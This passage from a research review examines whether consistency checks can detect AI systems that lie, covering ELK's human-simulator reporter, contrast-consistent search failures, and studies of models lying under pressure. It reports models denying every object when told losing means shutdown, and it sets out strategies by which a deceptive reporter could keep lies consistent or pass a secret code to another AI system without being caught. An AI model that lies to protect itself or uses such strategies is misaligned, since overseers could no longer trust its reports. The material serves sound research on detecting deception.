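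A consistent model of the world need not contain any information, though Paleka and colleagues seem right to have expected that passing a variety of checks would be difficult without one. A forecaster slightly more careful than one who says 50% to everything could treat each basic claim as a separate fair coin toss. It would give 25% to P-and-Q, 75% to P-or-Q, 25% to Q-but-not-P, and 50% to Q given P. This gives every possible world the same weight, so the forecaster passes all ten checks, provided that it recognises how the questions are logically related. Both forecasters still have a Brier score of 0.25 on the basic claims.

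### Staying in character

A system can also answer every question as some character would. An AI system playing an astronomer from 1800 would say that Uranus is the outermost planet and that no planet takes more than a century to orbit the Sun. Both answers are false, but they are consistent with each other. The system passes any check that the character's own beliefs would pass.

People contradict themselves, so a faithful imitation of a person would fail some checks. A system could avoid this by imitating a more consistent version of the person with the same false beliefs.

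### One lie and its consequences

These systems are all wrong about so much that a few questions with known answers would expose them. A system that lies selectively is harder to catch because it changes one claim, adjusts whatever depends on that claim, and otherwise reports what it believes.

One way a deceptive system can pass every check is to pretend it has learned that its lie is true and update accordingly. Suppose an AI system privately gives the four worlds in the dam example the weights used earlier: 0.1 for the dam failing with an earthquake, 0.2 for it failing without one, 0.1 for it standing with an earthquake, and 0.6 for it standing without one.

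The system assigns a 30% chance to the dam failing, but it tries to convince the engineer that the dam is safe. It removes the two worlds in which the dam fails and scales up the weights of the other two to 1/7 and 6/7, so that they add up to 1. All its answers now come from a single distribution, so it passes every check.

To keep the lie consistent, the system must also report a 14% chance of an earthquake instead of the 20% it believes, because dam failures and earthquakes tend to occur together in its model. If it reported 20% while also reporting a 14% chance given that the dam stands, it would violate the expected-evidence condition. An engineer with a reliable estimate of 20% from seismologists would notice that 14% was too low, but without such an estimate, nothing she knew would contradict the lie.

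A selective liar does best when lying about claims whose consequences nobody can verify independently. A lie may be much harder to keep consistent when it has thousands of consequences instead of one.

### The diamond and the camera

A system can also give consistent false answers without having chosen a falsehood to defend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how, using the example of the SmartVault, an imagined building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond from thieves.

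An AI system operates the machinery. It relies on a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

The footage can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some sequences of actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, sometimes in ways too complicated for a person to follow. But the predictor must represent the trick somehow to have predicted the footage correctly, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

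The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on simple cases where people are confident about what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce.

A direct translator reports what the predictor's model of the world implies. For example, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator would find which points the diamond occupies and name the place.

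A human simulator takes the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters give the same answers in every training case because people were right in all of them. Their training scores are therefore identical, and it is unclear which one training would produce. If people had mislabelled even one case, the human simulator would score better because it would copy the mistake. The difference between the reporters matters only when a trick is good enough to fool people. The translator then answers that the diamond is not in the vault, while the simulator answers that it is.

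The simulator's answers about any one scene are consistent with each other because a single observer would believe all of them. For example, it answers that the diamond is there, that the camera works and that nobody has swapped anything. It passes logical and probabilistic checks as long as the simulated observer is coherent. It also passes paraphrase checks, since the observer would give the same answer to both wordings.

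Comparing scenes is more promising. Suppose two scenes involve almost the same actions, but tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator would report tampering only where a person could see it, and someone comparing many such pairs might notice the pattern. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that show this pattern.

They object that a reporter could also learn to satisfy these checks by giving whatever answers looked consistent across scenes, instead of imitating a person's judgement of each scene. They suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. Choosing among several consistent stories seems to require a further criterion, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before. But they describe their argument as very far from conclusive, and they think that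 under some consistency check, honest answers might take much less computation than false ones.

Friedl and colleagues formalized this scenario as theorems. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. In one theorem, the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a system can learn. Every system that performs optimally under all conditions will then simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly.

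The other theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of ordinary pieces of code as working or broken, but miss subtle flaws in code written to fool her. A system trained on her labels might learn to predict whether code works or to predict her verdict. Training that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce either.

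This second theorem shows that a risk exists but does not measure its size. Adding consistency checks to training would remove the risk only if no simulator could pass them.

### Sincere or dishonest?

A sincere system could have given any of the answers described so far, for the reasons in the middle column.

| Answers | Why a sincere system might give them | Why a dishonest system might give them |
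|---|---|---|
| From one false world | Its training data described that world | It wants people to believe in that world |
| A coin toss for every claim | It has no information | It is hiding what it knows |
| Those of a fixed character | It shares the character's beliefs | It knows better but stays in character |
| True except for one claim and its consequences | It is mistaken about that claim | It is lying about that claim |
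| What a human observer would believe | It knows no more than the observer | Training rewarded answers that people believed |

Mistaken and deceptive systems need different remedies. Better information would correct a mistaken system, but a deceptive one might use it to make its false claims more convincing.

The last row is a borderline case. Under the definition that Ren and colleagues follow, lying requires saying something one believes is false and intending the listener to accept it. A human simulator need not intend anything, but it can still be dishonest in the sense that its answers don't report what the system has worked out. That can occur just because training happened to select a simulator.

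Researchers need more than consistent answers to tell whether a model is saying what it believes. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, lists several kinds of further evidence. A model might state its real belief in its written reasoning, reveal it while carrying out a task, or admit it after further training that undoes its secrecy. However, the new training data could create the belief that the training seems to reveal. The study doesn't claim that any of these approaches is enough alone.

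### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Contrast-consistent search examines a model's activations instead of its answers, but consistency doesn't distinguish truth from other features there either. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the method's penalty perfectly.

The proof is short. Let p⁺ and p⁻ again be the probe's numbers for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, and let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0. It could give 1 to questions with an even number of letters, for example. Now take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the penalty, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², becomes

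[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.

The second term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², becomes min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The total penalty is therefore 0, and no probe for truth can have a lower one. The probe's output for each question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h, so the probe sorts questions by their number of letters.

A set of n questions has 2ⁿ such rules, and all of them have zero penalty. This is the earlier count of possible worlds, applied to a test in which negation is the only logical relation.

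A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any rule g, there is a probe with the same penalty whose verdicts match g exactly. Subtracting both of the original probe's numbers from 1 wherever its verdict differs from g produces this new probe.

This second result requires a small correction to the penalty, which originally rewarded numbers near 0 but not numbers near 1. Under the original penalty, a probe that gave the same number to everything would do best at 0.4, where the penalty is 0.20, rather than at 0.5, where it is 0.25. Farquhar and colleagues removed this bias by treating 0 and 1 alike.

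### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether searches find the wrong feature in practice. They used three language models, the largest being DeepMind's Chinchilla, and compared contrast-consistent search with two standard methods for finding the main divisions in data. One finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other sorts the activations into two clusters.

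In the simplest experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a question about whether it was positive or negative, followed by a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed". On Chinchilla, adding this word reduced all three methods to 50% accuracy on the reviews, no better than guessing. The two standard methods had mostly learned to identify the added word. Contrast-consistent search gave different results depending on its random starting values, and many of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

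These words wouldn't appear in a real dataset, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, either positive or negative. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations did contain the right answer. An instruction-tuned version of one of the smaller models was more resistant, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

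In a subtler version, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and worked examples showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gave the wrong answer when the text was about a company. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on companies but remained accurate on other topics. The two standard methods mostly still gave the right answer.

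These results don't prove that the probes found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the film experiment, a probe might only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Either way, what it found satisfied the negation condition but wasn't the truth about the review.

They also tested prompt changes that a well-meaning user might make. Telling Chinchilla to take each question literally and avoid popular myths improved the methods' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But someone without labels would have no principled way to choose between this prompt and the original.

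### When something stands out more than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried more natural distractions and a wider range of methods. They tested contrast-consistent search, direct questioning, bootstrapping, and probes trained on an easy task with known answers. The task was comparing the sizes of numbers, and they hoped the probes would carry over to harder tasks.

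One set of tests used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. In the sycophancy version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added extra punctuation to a random solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. When they changed its tense, most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues think mentioning the professor lowered accuracy more because agreement with a person stands out more to the model.

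Another dataset, LIAR, labels political statements for accuracy and for whether they lean left or right, and the two labels are unrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. But when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, almost every method still followed political leaning. The only exceptions were ensembles of many probes built from the main directions of variation in the activations.

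The result was similar for online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

The researchers hoped ensembles would help because one of many probes might pick up the truth even if the most prominent feature was something else. They weighted the probes either by how well each agreed with the others or by how well it did on the easy labelled task. They also tried training a single probe on both consistency and easy labels. These methods sometimes did better than the rest, but none was reliable. For instance, the ensembles that avoided political leaning on LIAR still followed toxicity in the online comments.

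Easy labels helped most in a test of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, a probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 on the larger of two Llama models, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On the smaller model, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67. Canavan and colleagues report that unsupervised methods did poorly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples, partly because salient features such as length were a problem here too.

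Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but every unsupervised or easy-label method was nearly as confident about the politics, or more so. Some purely unsupervised methods only learned to separate maths from politics, and bootstrapping marked all the liberal answers as correct.

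The study has limits. It tested the bootstrapping method, which takes less compute, instead of internal coherence maximization. It also left out methods that retrain the model, and most of its experiments used a small, eight-billion-parameter model.

### Would a search find the false solutions?

Defenders of consistency methods can accept the theorem but deny that it matters much, because it shows that a probe for any feature exists, not that a search would find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For example, a search can't find a probe for the number of letters in a question if the model's activations don't represent that number in a form the probe can read. The result of a search depends on which features the model represents prominently, and truth was often among them on the ordinary datasets that Burns and colleagues used.

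Further conditions would also rule out many false solutions. For example, suppose a prompt about P and a prompt about Q both end in the random word "Shed", while a prompt about P-and-Q ends in "Banana". Checking conjunctions would expose a probe that counted "Shed" as true, because that probe would accept P and Q but reject P-and-Q.

The same check wouldn't expose a probe for a character's beliefs, because a coherent character who accepts P and Q also accepts P-and-Q. Farquhar and colleagues report Burns's reply that a model probably contains only a few such features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. If they are right, adding logical conditions will rule out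 probes for arbitrary features, such as the word "banana", but not probes for the beliefs of a coherent character, such as an astronomer of 1800.

So the dispute is about which consistent feature stands out most, and the experiments suggest that the answer varies with the dataset. The methods did well at finding truth when no other feature competed with it, but in other cases they picked out a professor's opinion, political leaning or toxicity instead. The sceptics' objection holds even if the methods sometimes find truth, because people would use them where they have no labels and so couldn't tell which feature had been found. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where it could fail without anyone knowing until the consequences were catastrophic.

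All of these distractions arose by accident or came from the researchers. Canavan and colleagues did not test a model that was trying to interfere with the search.

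## Whether consistent lying can be made too costly

A lie that passes every check may exist and still be hard to keep up. An honest system only has to report what it has worked out, while a lying system also has to work out what else would be true if the lie were true, and answer questions to match. If that extra work grows quickly with the number and variety of questions, asking enough of them would make honesty easier than lying.

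Fluri and colleagues assumed that lying consistently is harder than answering honestly when they suggested using their checks to detect lies, but they didn't test this. A lying system might make mistakes that an honest one wouldn't, and so get caught. Or consistent lies might take so much more computation than honest answers that training would tend to produce an honest system.

### Comparing answers about different scenes

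Christiano and colleagues hoped that the amount of computation a reporter needs could help to select an honest one for the SmartVault. A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, considers each scene separately, so its answers about different scenes may be incompatible. They meant to exploit this by penalizing suspicious patterns across scenes.

To avoid the penalty, a dishonest reporter would have to consider other scenes before answering about the current one. If the trainers choose scenes at random, the reporter can't determine which others affect the penalty, and the number of possible scenes is exponentially large.

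Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result in complexity theory about "provers" that try to convince a weak verifier of a claim. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply using a manageable amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate, like suspects whom police question in separate rooms, must give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked. In general, they can't work out a convincing false story even in exponential time, so the verifier can trust two provers on a much wider class of claims.

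The comparison is less encouraging than it looks because the theorem concerns mathematical claims, and a false mathematical claim is false in every possible world. A false claim that a dam will stand is still true in many possible worlds, so two suspects could agree on one of those worlds beforehand and answer any question as if it were the real one, without communicating again.

### An action that nobody can explain

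Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example of a pattern that would expose a human simulator. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Normally the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond seems to be in place. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Now suppose the SmartVault's actions include a harmless-looking step, such as reading one memory location over and over. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and lead to camera tampering, so it raises its estimate of the chance of tampering to 49%. Its estimate of the chance of a successful defence is still 1%, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about 50% of the time. A person who sees the step but doesn't understand it still puts the chance of tampering at 1%.

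A direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities. It assigns 49% to tampering, 1% to a successful defence, and 0.49% to both together, consistent with the two events being independent.

A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage, in which the diamond looks safe half the time. A person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the simulator gives each a probability of about 25%. But either explanation is enough on its own, so a person would rarely infer both. If each has a 1% chance of happening, the person expects both to happen 0.01% of the time and the diamond to look safe 1.99% of the time, so both explanations would apply to only about one safe-looking scene in 200.

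| After the unexplained step | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Chance of a successful defence | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of both | 0.25% | 0.49% |
| Chance of both if they were independent | 6% | 0.49% |

(Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the simulator's chance of both, which is the share among scenes where the diamond looks safe.)

The strange negative correlation appears only across the simulator's answers about many scenes that include the step. Trainers can find it without knowing how often tampering really occurs, just by noticing that the diamond looks safe more often after this step than a person would expect. That implies a human simulator would produce a negative correlation. If the diamond looked safe less often than expected, the correlation would be positive.

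The independence is a simplification. The SmartVault might have the resources either to tamper or to defend the diamond, but not both, in which case an honest reporter would also give a negative correlation. The simulator's correlation would still be stronger, but the trainers would have to judge how strong a correlation indicates a simulator.

### The game of looking consistent

A dishonest reporter could respond to this penalty by learning to look consistent across scenes. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, so the question is whether cheating would be easier than honest translation.

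Christiano and colleagues sketch a cheating strategy for the tampering check. The reporter starts with the human simulator's answers and looks for pairs of claims whose correlation would reveal that it is cheating. It then shifts its probabilities to push each correlation the other way, while leaving its predictions about the footage alone. It continues until the penalties it avoids outweigh what it loses by making its answers less convincing. Nobody has shown in detail that this would work, and Christiano and colleagues say that someone would have to write the strategy out precisely to be sure. But a cheating reporter could score better than an honest one, because the check depends on a person's beliefs, and honest answers will sometimes conflict with those beliefs.

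The computation needed to cheat depends mainly on the size of the person's model of the world, because most of it goes into predicting what the person would find suspicious. Honest translation requires finding the diamond in the predictor's model, which may be vastly larger. If the predictor grows while the person's understanding stays the same, honest translation could require more computation while cheating might not.

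One step in the cheating strategy does seem to depend on the predictor. The reporter has to learn whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe, which could mean running the predictor on several scenes. Christiano and colleagues think a medium-sized model might be enough instead. If a person's model has size N, a model of size 2N might reveal most of the person's mistakes. The reporter could run that model many times with little computation compared with searching a predictor of size 10¹² × N.

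Christiano and colleagues admit that none of this is conclusive. They were deliberately pessimistic and rejected a proposal if they could describe one plausible case in which it failed, so their argument doesn't imply that cheating would usually be easy. The approach could also be useful even if honesty isn't the easiest policy overall. If the best dishonest reporter had to translate honestly somewhere in its calculations, researchers might be able to extract that part.

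### A random story for each scene

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals submitted in early 2022. One family of proposals would reward a reporter for giving different answers when different things happen. If two scenes have identical footage but the diamond is safe in only one, a human simulator gives the same answers about both, but a direct translator doesn't.

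A reporter could earn this reward by randomising. It would use the predictor's internal state as a random seed, pick one possible world that fits the footage, and answer every question as if that world were the real one. Its answers would vary from scene to scene and be consistent within each scene, but they would give no information about whether the diamond was really there. It wouldn't need to store its earlier answers, because the same scene would always produce the same seed.

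This reporter would still fail the tampering check, because picking worlds at random according to a person's beliefs reproduces the correlations in those beliefs. To pass both checks, it would have to adjust those correlations as well as randomise. Adding varied checks therefore makes dishonesty more complicated, but not necessarily harder than honesty.

Consistency more clearly makes lying harder in another group of proposals, which would reward a reporter for giving answers that help a second AI system. A dishonest reporter could use its answers to questions that people can't settle as a secret code for the second system. Requiring those answers to be consistent would make the code much harder to compute. But the reporter could still use answers about details that affect almost nothing else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center considered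 this possibility a further pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to proposals that failed only because of it.

### How many questions would expose a slip?

Even if a system has learned to lie, it may do so imperfectly. Suppose that a liar fails to adjust a share s of the answers that depend on its lie, and that a tester makes n random checks on those answers. If slips occur independently and always show up as a violation, the chance of catching at least one is

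1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

A tester who makes 100 consistency checks has an 87% chance of catching a liar who fails to adjust 2% of the answers that depend on the lie, but no number of checks will catch a liar who adjusts all of them.

The first figure is optimistic for a tester who doesn't know what the lie is about, because most of her questions will be unrelated to it. If only one check in 20 involves a dependent answer, the chance of finding a slip falls from 2% to 0.1% per check.

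| Chance of finding a slip per check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether consistency checks can deter lying therefore depends on how close to zero a capable liar can bring its inconsistency. The system that lied about the dam reached zero simply by answering every question with its honest estimate on the assumption that the dam would stand.

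Any system that reasons well about hypothetical questions can use this method, and people want forecasting systems to have that skill. The liar's slips would be about as common as an honest system's mistakes on hypothetical questions. In Potash's tests, the best current models' conditional estimates were already closely consistent with their direct answers. I think this is the best reason to doubt that consistent lying will stay difficult. The liar has to add one assumption to each question, and the extra work per question doesn't obviously grow with the number of questions.

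### Separate sessions and surprise questions

Lying consistently is easier for a model that can reread its earlier answers. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) includes a sample dialogue in which a model has falsely said that the capital of France is Madrid. When asked about the capital's attractions, the model refers to its earlier answer and names the Prado, and it answers no when asked whether Montmartre is in the capital.

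If a tester asks each question in a new session, the model has no earlier answers to consult. A model that improvises its lies might name Madrid in one session and Rome in the next, but one that follows a fixed rule, from its training or instructions, would name Madrid every time. Separate sessions also help less if the system can save notes between them.

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) tested models in a guessing game. The model secretly chose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answered general questions about it. The researchers then copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy. A model that said no to every object on the list had contradicted itself, although no single copy contained a contradiction.

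| Model | Rules only | Told that being identified means losing | Told that losing means being shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

The table gives the share of games in which a model denied every object. Longer lists count for more in the averages, because the researchers ran each list in every possible order and weighted all runs equally. The list of five planets has 120 orders, so it accounts for 40% of the runs.

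This test works because any consistent story requires the model to say yes in exactly one copy, and saying yes loses the game. A model trying to win in every copy therefore can't lie consistently. A model that had chosen the apple could have claimed the pear in every copy without being caught, but it would still have lost one game. Testers could look for other situations in which every consistent story works against the liar's goal. Most questions about the world aren't like this, since one false story about a dam, for example, can serve a liar's purpose in every session.

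Surprise questions make it harder to prepare a story. Researchers have automated this kind of questioning. *PICon* (2026) instructs a model to act as an interrogator who assumes that the person being questioned has an invented identity. If the person claims to have a job, the interrogator asks for the company, then the job title, the manager's name, the office's location and the route to work. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) extracts claims from a model's explanation of an answer, then writes yes-or-no questions and the answers a consistent model should give.

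Indirect questions can expose a lie that direct questions miss. For *Did you lie?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained models to believe that the user was female, or male, and to deny knowing the user's gender. A model trained to believe the user was female denied knowing when asked directly, but used the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. On new questions where the user's gender was relevant, models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time, either in their answers or in their written reasoning. But the researchers had trained them to act on the belief as well as to deny it, and a model trained to hide the belief everywhere might choose the neutral translation.

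### Is deception less stable than honesty?

Lying might also be harder to sustain if deceptive answers are easier to disturb than honest ones. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with dilemmas that put a price on honesty. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chooses between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning.

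The models, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, preferred the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. They usually became more honest after reasoning. The researchers then reworded the dilemmas, sampled new answers, and added random noise to the models' activations as they reasoned. In all three tests, deceptive answers changed to honest ones more often than honest answers changed to deceptive ones.

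Part of this difference may arise because the less common answer is more likely to change when a model is sampled again. Suppose a model chose the honest option at random 80% of the time in every dilemma. If the researchers sampled again, 80% of its deceptive answers would change and only 20% of its honest ones would, even though neither kind was harder to maintain.

Another experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers took pairs of reasoning traces that led to the same kind of choice and recorded the model's internal state at the end of each. They moved gradually from one state to the other and checked whether the model kept giving the same answer. The table shows how often the probability of that answer stayed above 50% throughout.

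| Model | Honest pairs | Deceptive pairs | Honest pairs, with heavy noise | Deceptive pairs, with heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |

Deception was clearly more fragile in Olmo and the larger Gemma model. The other two models showed no difference without noise, and their differences with noise were small enough to be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller or more scattered regions of a model's internal space. If so, the reason may be how developers trained these models rather than anything about lying in general. The researchers themselves ask whether training models to follow instructions makes deception fragile.

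The study also measured whether models recommend deception in a single choice. No model had to tell a lie and then defend it, which is what a consistency check would test.

### Keeping up a story under questioning

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*. They told models to deceive the user consistently throughout a conversation, then asked 600 trivia, translation and maths questions. When a model gave a false answer to a question it could normally answer correctly, they gave it an unrelated task and then a follow-up question. For trivia, this was the original question reworded, while for maths and translation it built on the false answer.

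OpenAI's o1 lied in 71% of its first answers when the instruction came from the system prompt, which a chatbot's operator writes. After a first lie, it lied again in 91% of follow-ups, and 75% of those second lies were consistent with the first, so it lied consistently in about 69% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 also lied in most of their first answers, but in only 7% to 8% of follow-ups. About half of those second lies were consistent with the first, so these models lied consistently in at most 5% of cases.

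A slip rate of 31% is far above the 2% in the earlier calculation. If it applied independently to every follow-up, o1 would slip at least once in ten questions about 98% of the time. But these models are from 2024, and Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that they failed because they were poor at multi-step reasoning. Newer models are much better at it. Some of the apparent honesty may also have been forgetfulness, since a model that returns to the truth after a distraction may have lost track of an instruction.

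The collapse of a false story can also be misleading. In a transcript from *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026), a language model plays a kidnapper. The player claims that a character named Abel had a GPS device that the police can track. No such device existed in the game, but the model had the kidnapper panic, confess, and admit inventing Abel. The researchers attribute this to the model accepting whatever the player says as real. Such a model might abandon a true story just as easily, so the confession isn't good evidence that true stories are more stable than false ones.

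### Does greater capability favour the liar or the questioner?

The questioner has an advantage because finding one slip is enough. But better reasoning helps the liar avoid slips as well as helping the questioner find them.

Hidden-identity games give some evidence about which effect is larger. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret opponent through conversation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that as models' general ability increased, they improved in both roles, but faster as villagers. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), which used a smaller version of the game, found no uniform advantage for larger models. The lightweight Grok 3 Mini identified the liar 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

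Other results are less favourable to the questioner. *WOLF* (2025) summarises several earlier studies in which models lied convincingly but were bad at noticing lies. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games between GPT-4o agents with 28 between people, and a detector identified the liars less accurately in the GPT-4o games. Players in all these games can win by being persuasive or saying little, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a liar can keep a large set of answers consistent.

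A system's ability to lie consistently is also different from its tendency to lie. *DecepEval* (2026) measured how often models deceived when given a reason to. More capable models generally deceived less in tool-use tasks, but slightly more in coding. At similar coding ability, Claude models deceived more than GPT models under pressure, so capability alone doesn't explain the differences.

*Did you lie?* has the broadest evidence on whether lies become easier to detect as models become more capable. The researchers prompted 31 models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, to lie about facts they knew, then tested four lie detectors. One checks for a telltale pattern in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a suspected lie. Two use the model's activations, and the fourth uses its written reasoning. All four worked better on more capable models, with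 rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

That is encouraging for the questioner, but it applies to models that lied because they were prompted to. The researchers also tested 13 models that they had trained to hide something. The median accuracy of the detector based on unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The best activation-based detector fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The detector based on written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

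The detector that asks unrelated questions also did badly when the researchers used prompts to produce one of the same hidden behaviours, so training isn't the whole explanation. But the best activation-based detector did well on the prompted version, so training probably did make those lies harder for it to detect. All 13 trained models were built on two similar base models of the same size, and the researchers leave open whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as models become more capable.

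## Whether an inconsistent answer is a sign of dishonesty

An inconsistent answer is weak evidence of dishonesty because honest systems often give inconsistent answers too. OpenAI's o1-mini had no reason to lie about its forecasts, yet it failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites. Suppose that one system in ten is dishonest, and that dishonest systems fail such a check 70% of the time while honest ones fail 58% of the time, as o1-mini did. A dishonest system is then only about 1.2 times as likely to fail as an honest one, so a failure raises the probability of dishonesty from 10% to about 12%. A tester can learn more from a contradiction only by ruling out innocent explanations.

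### Innocent causes and how to test for them

Suppose the engineer's AI system answers yes when she asks whether the dam will stand and yes when she asks whether it will fail.

| Cause | How it could produce the two answers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The system chooses its words partly at random | Repeat the identical question many times |
| Different meanings | A dam that leaks badly could both "fail" and "stand" | List the plausible readings of each question |
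| Changed context | An earlier message in one session mentioned a crack | Use fresh sessions and shuffle irrelevant details |
| Ignorance | The system has no view and guesses | Supply the missing facts and ask again |
| Limited reasoning | It has the facts but fails to connect them | Shorten the problem or allow more reasoning |

Repeating a question gives the tester a baseline for how much a model's answers vary by chance. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave matching answers 96.4% of the time on identical prompts, but only 87.9% of the time when the same problem appeared in different forms. Noise therefore explains only some of the disagreement across forms. On negation problems, Qwen3.5-27B gave matching answers 81.8% of the time on identical prompts and 60.2% of the time when the question was negated. A tester who measured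 only the second figure would mistake a good deal of ordinary noise for an effect of negation.

Ambiguity needs a different test, because a model can answer an ambiguous question consistently. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name a sport. A model that always assumed football would give the same answer every time. The paper's method therefore estimates ambiguity from a list of plausible interpretations, without asking the model to answer the question.

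The order of the options can affect a model's answer. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 multiple-choice science questions, the model tended to avoid option D regardless of its content. A preference like this makes a model contradict itself when the options are reordered. It also makes the model's answers agree when the order stays the same, but because of the options' positions rather than their content.

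Testers can also create contradictions by misreading the answers. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, an answer letter matched the first piece of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. Dragonevskiy threw out the first run.

### When scattered answers mean ignorance

The best-known diagnostic use of inconsistency treats it as a sign of ignorance. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D.

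Their method has three steps.

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with settings that let the answers vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), and calculate the entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c).

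The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. A simpler version counts the answers in each group. If ten answers about sotorasib split six to four between two meanings, this version gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30.

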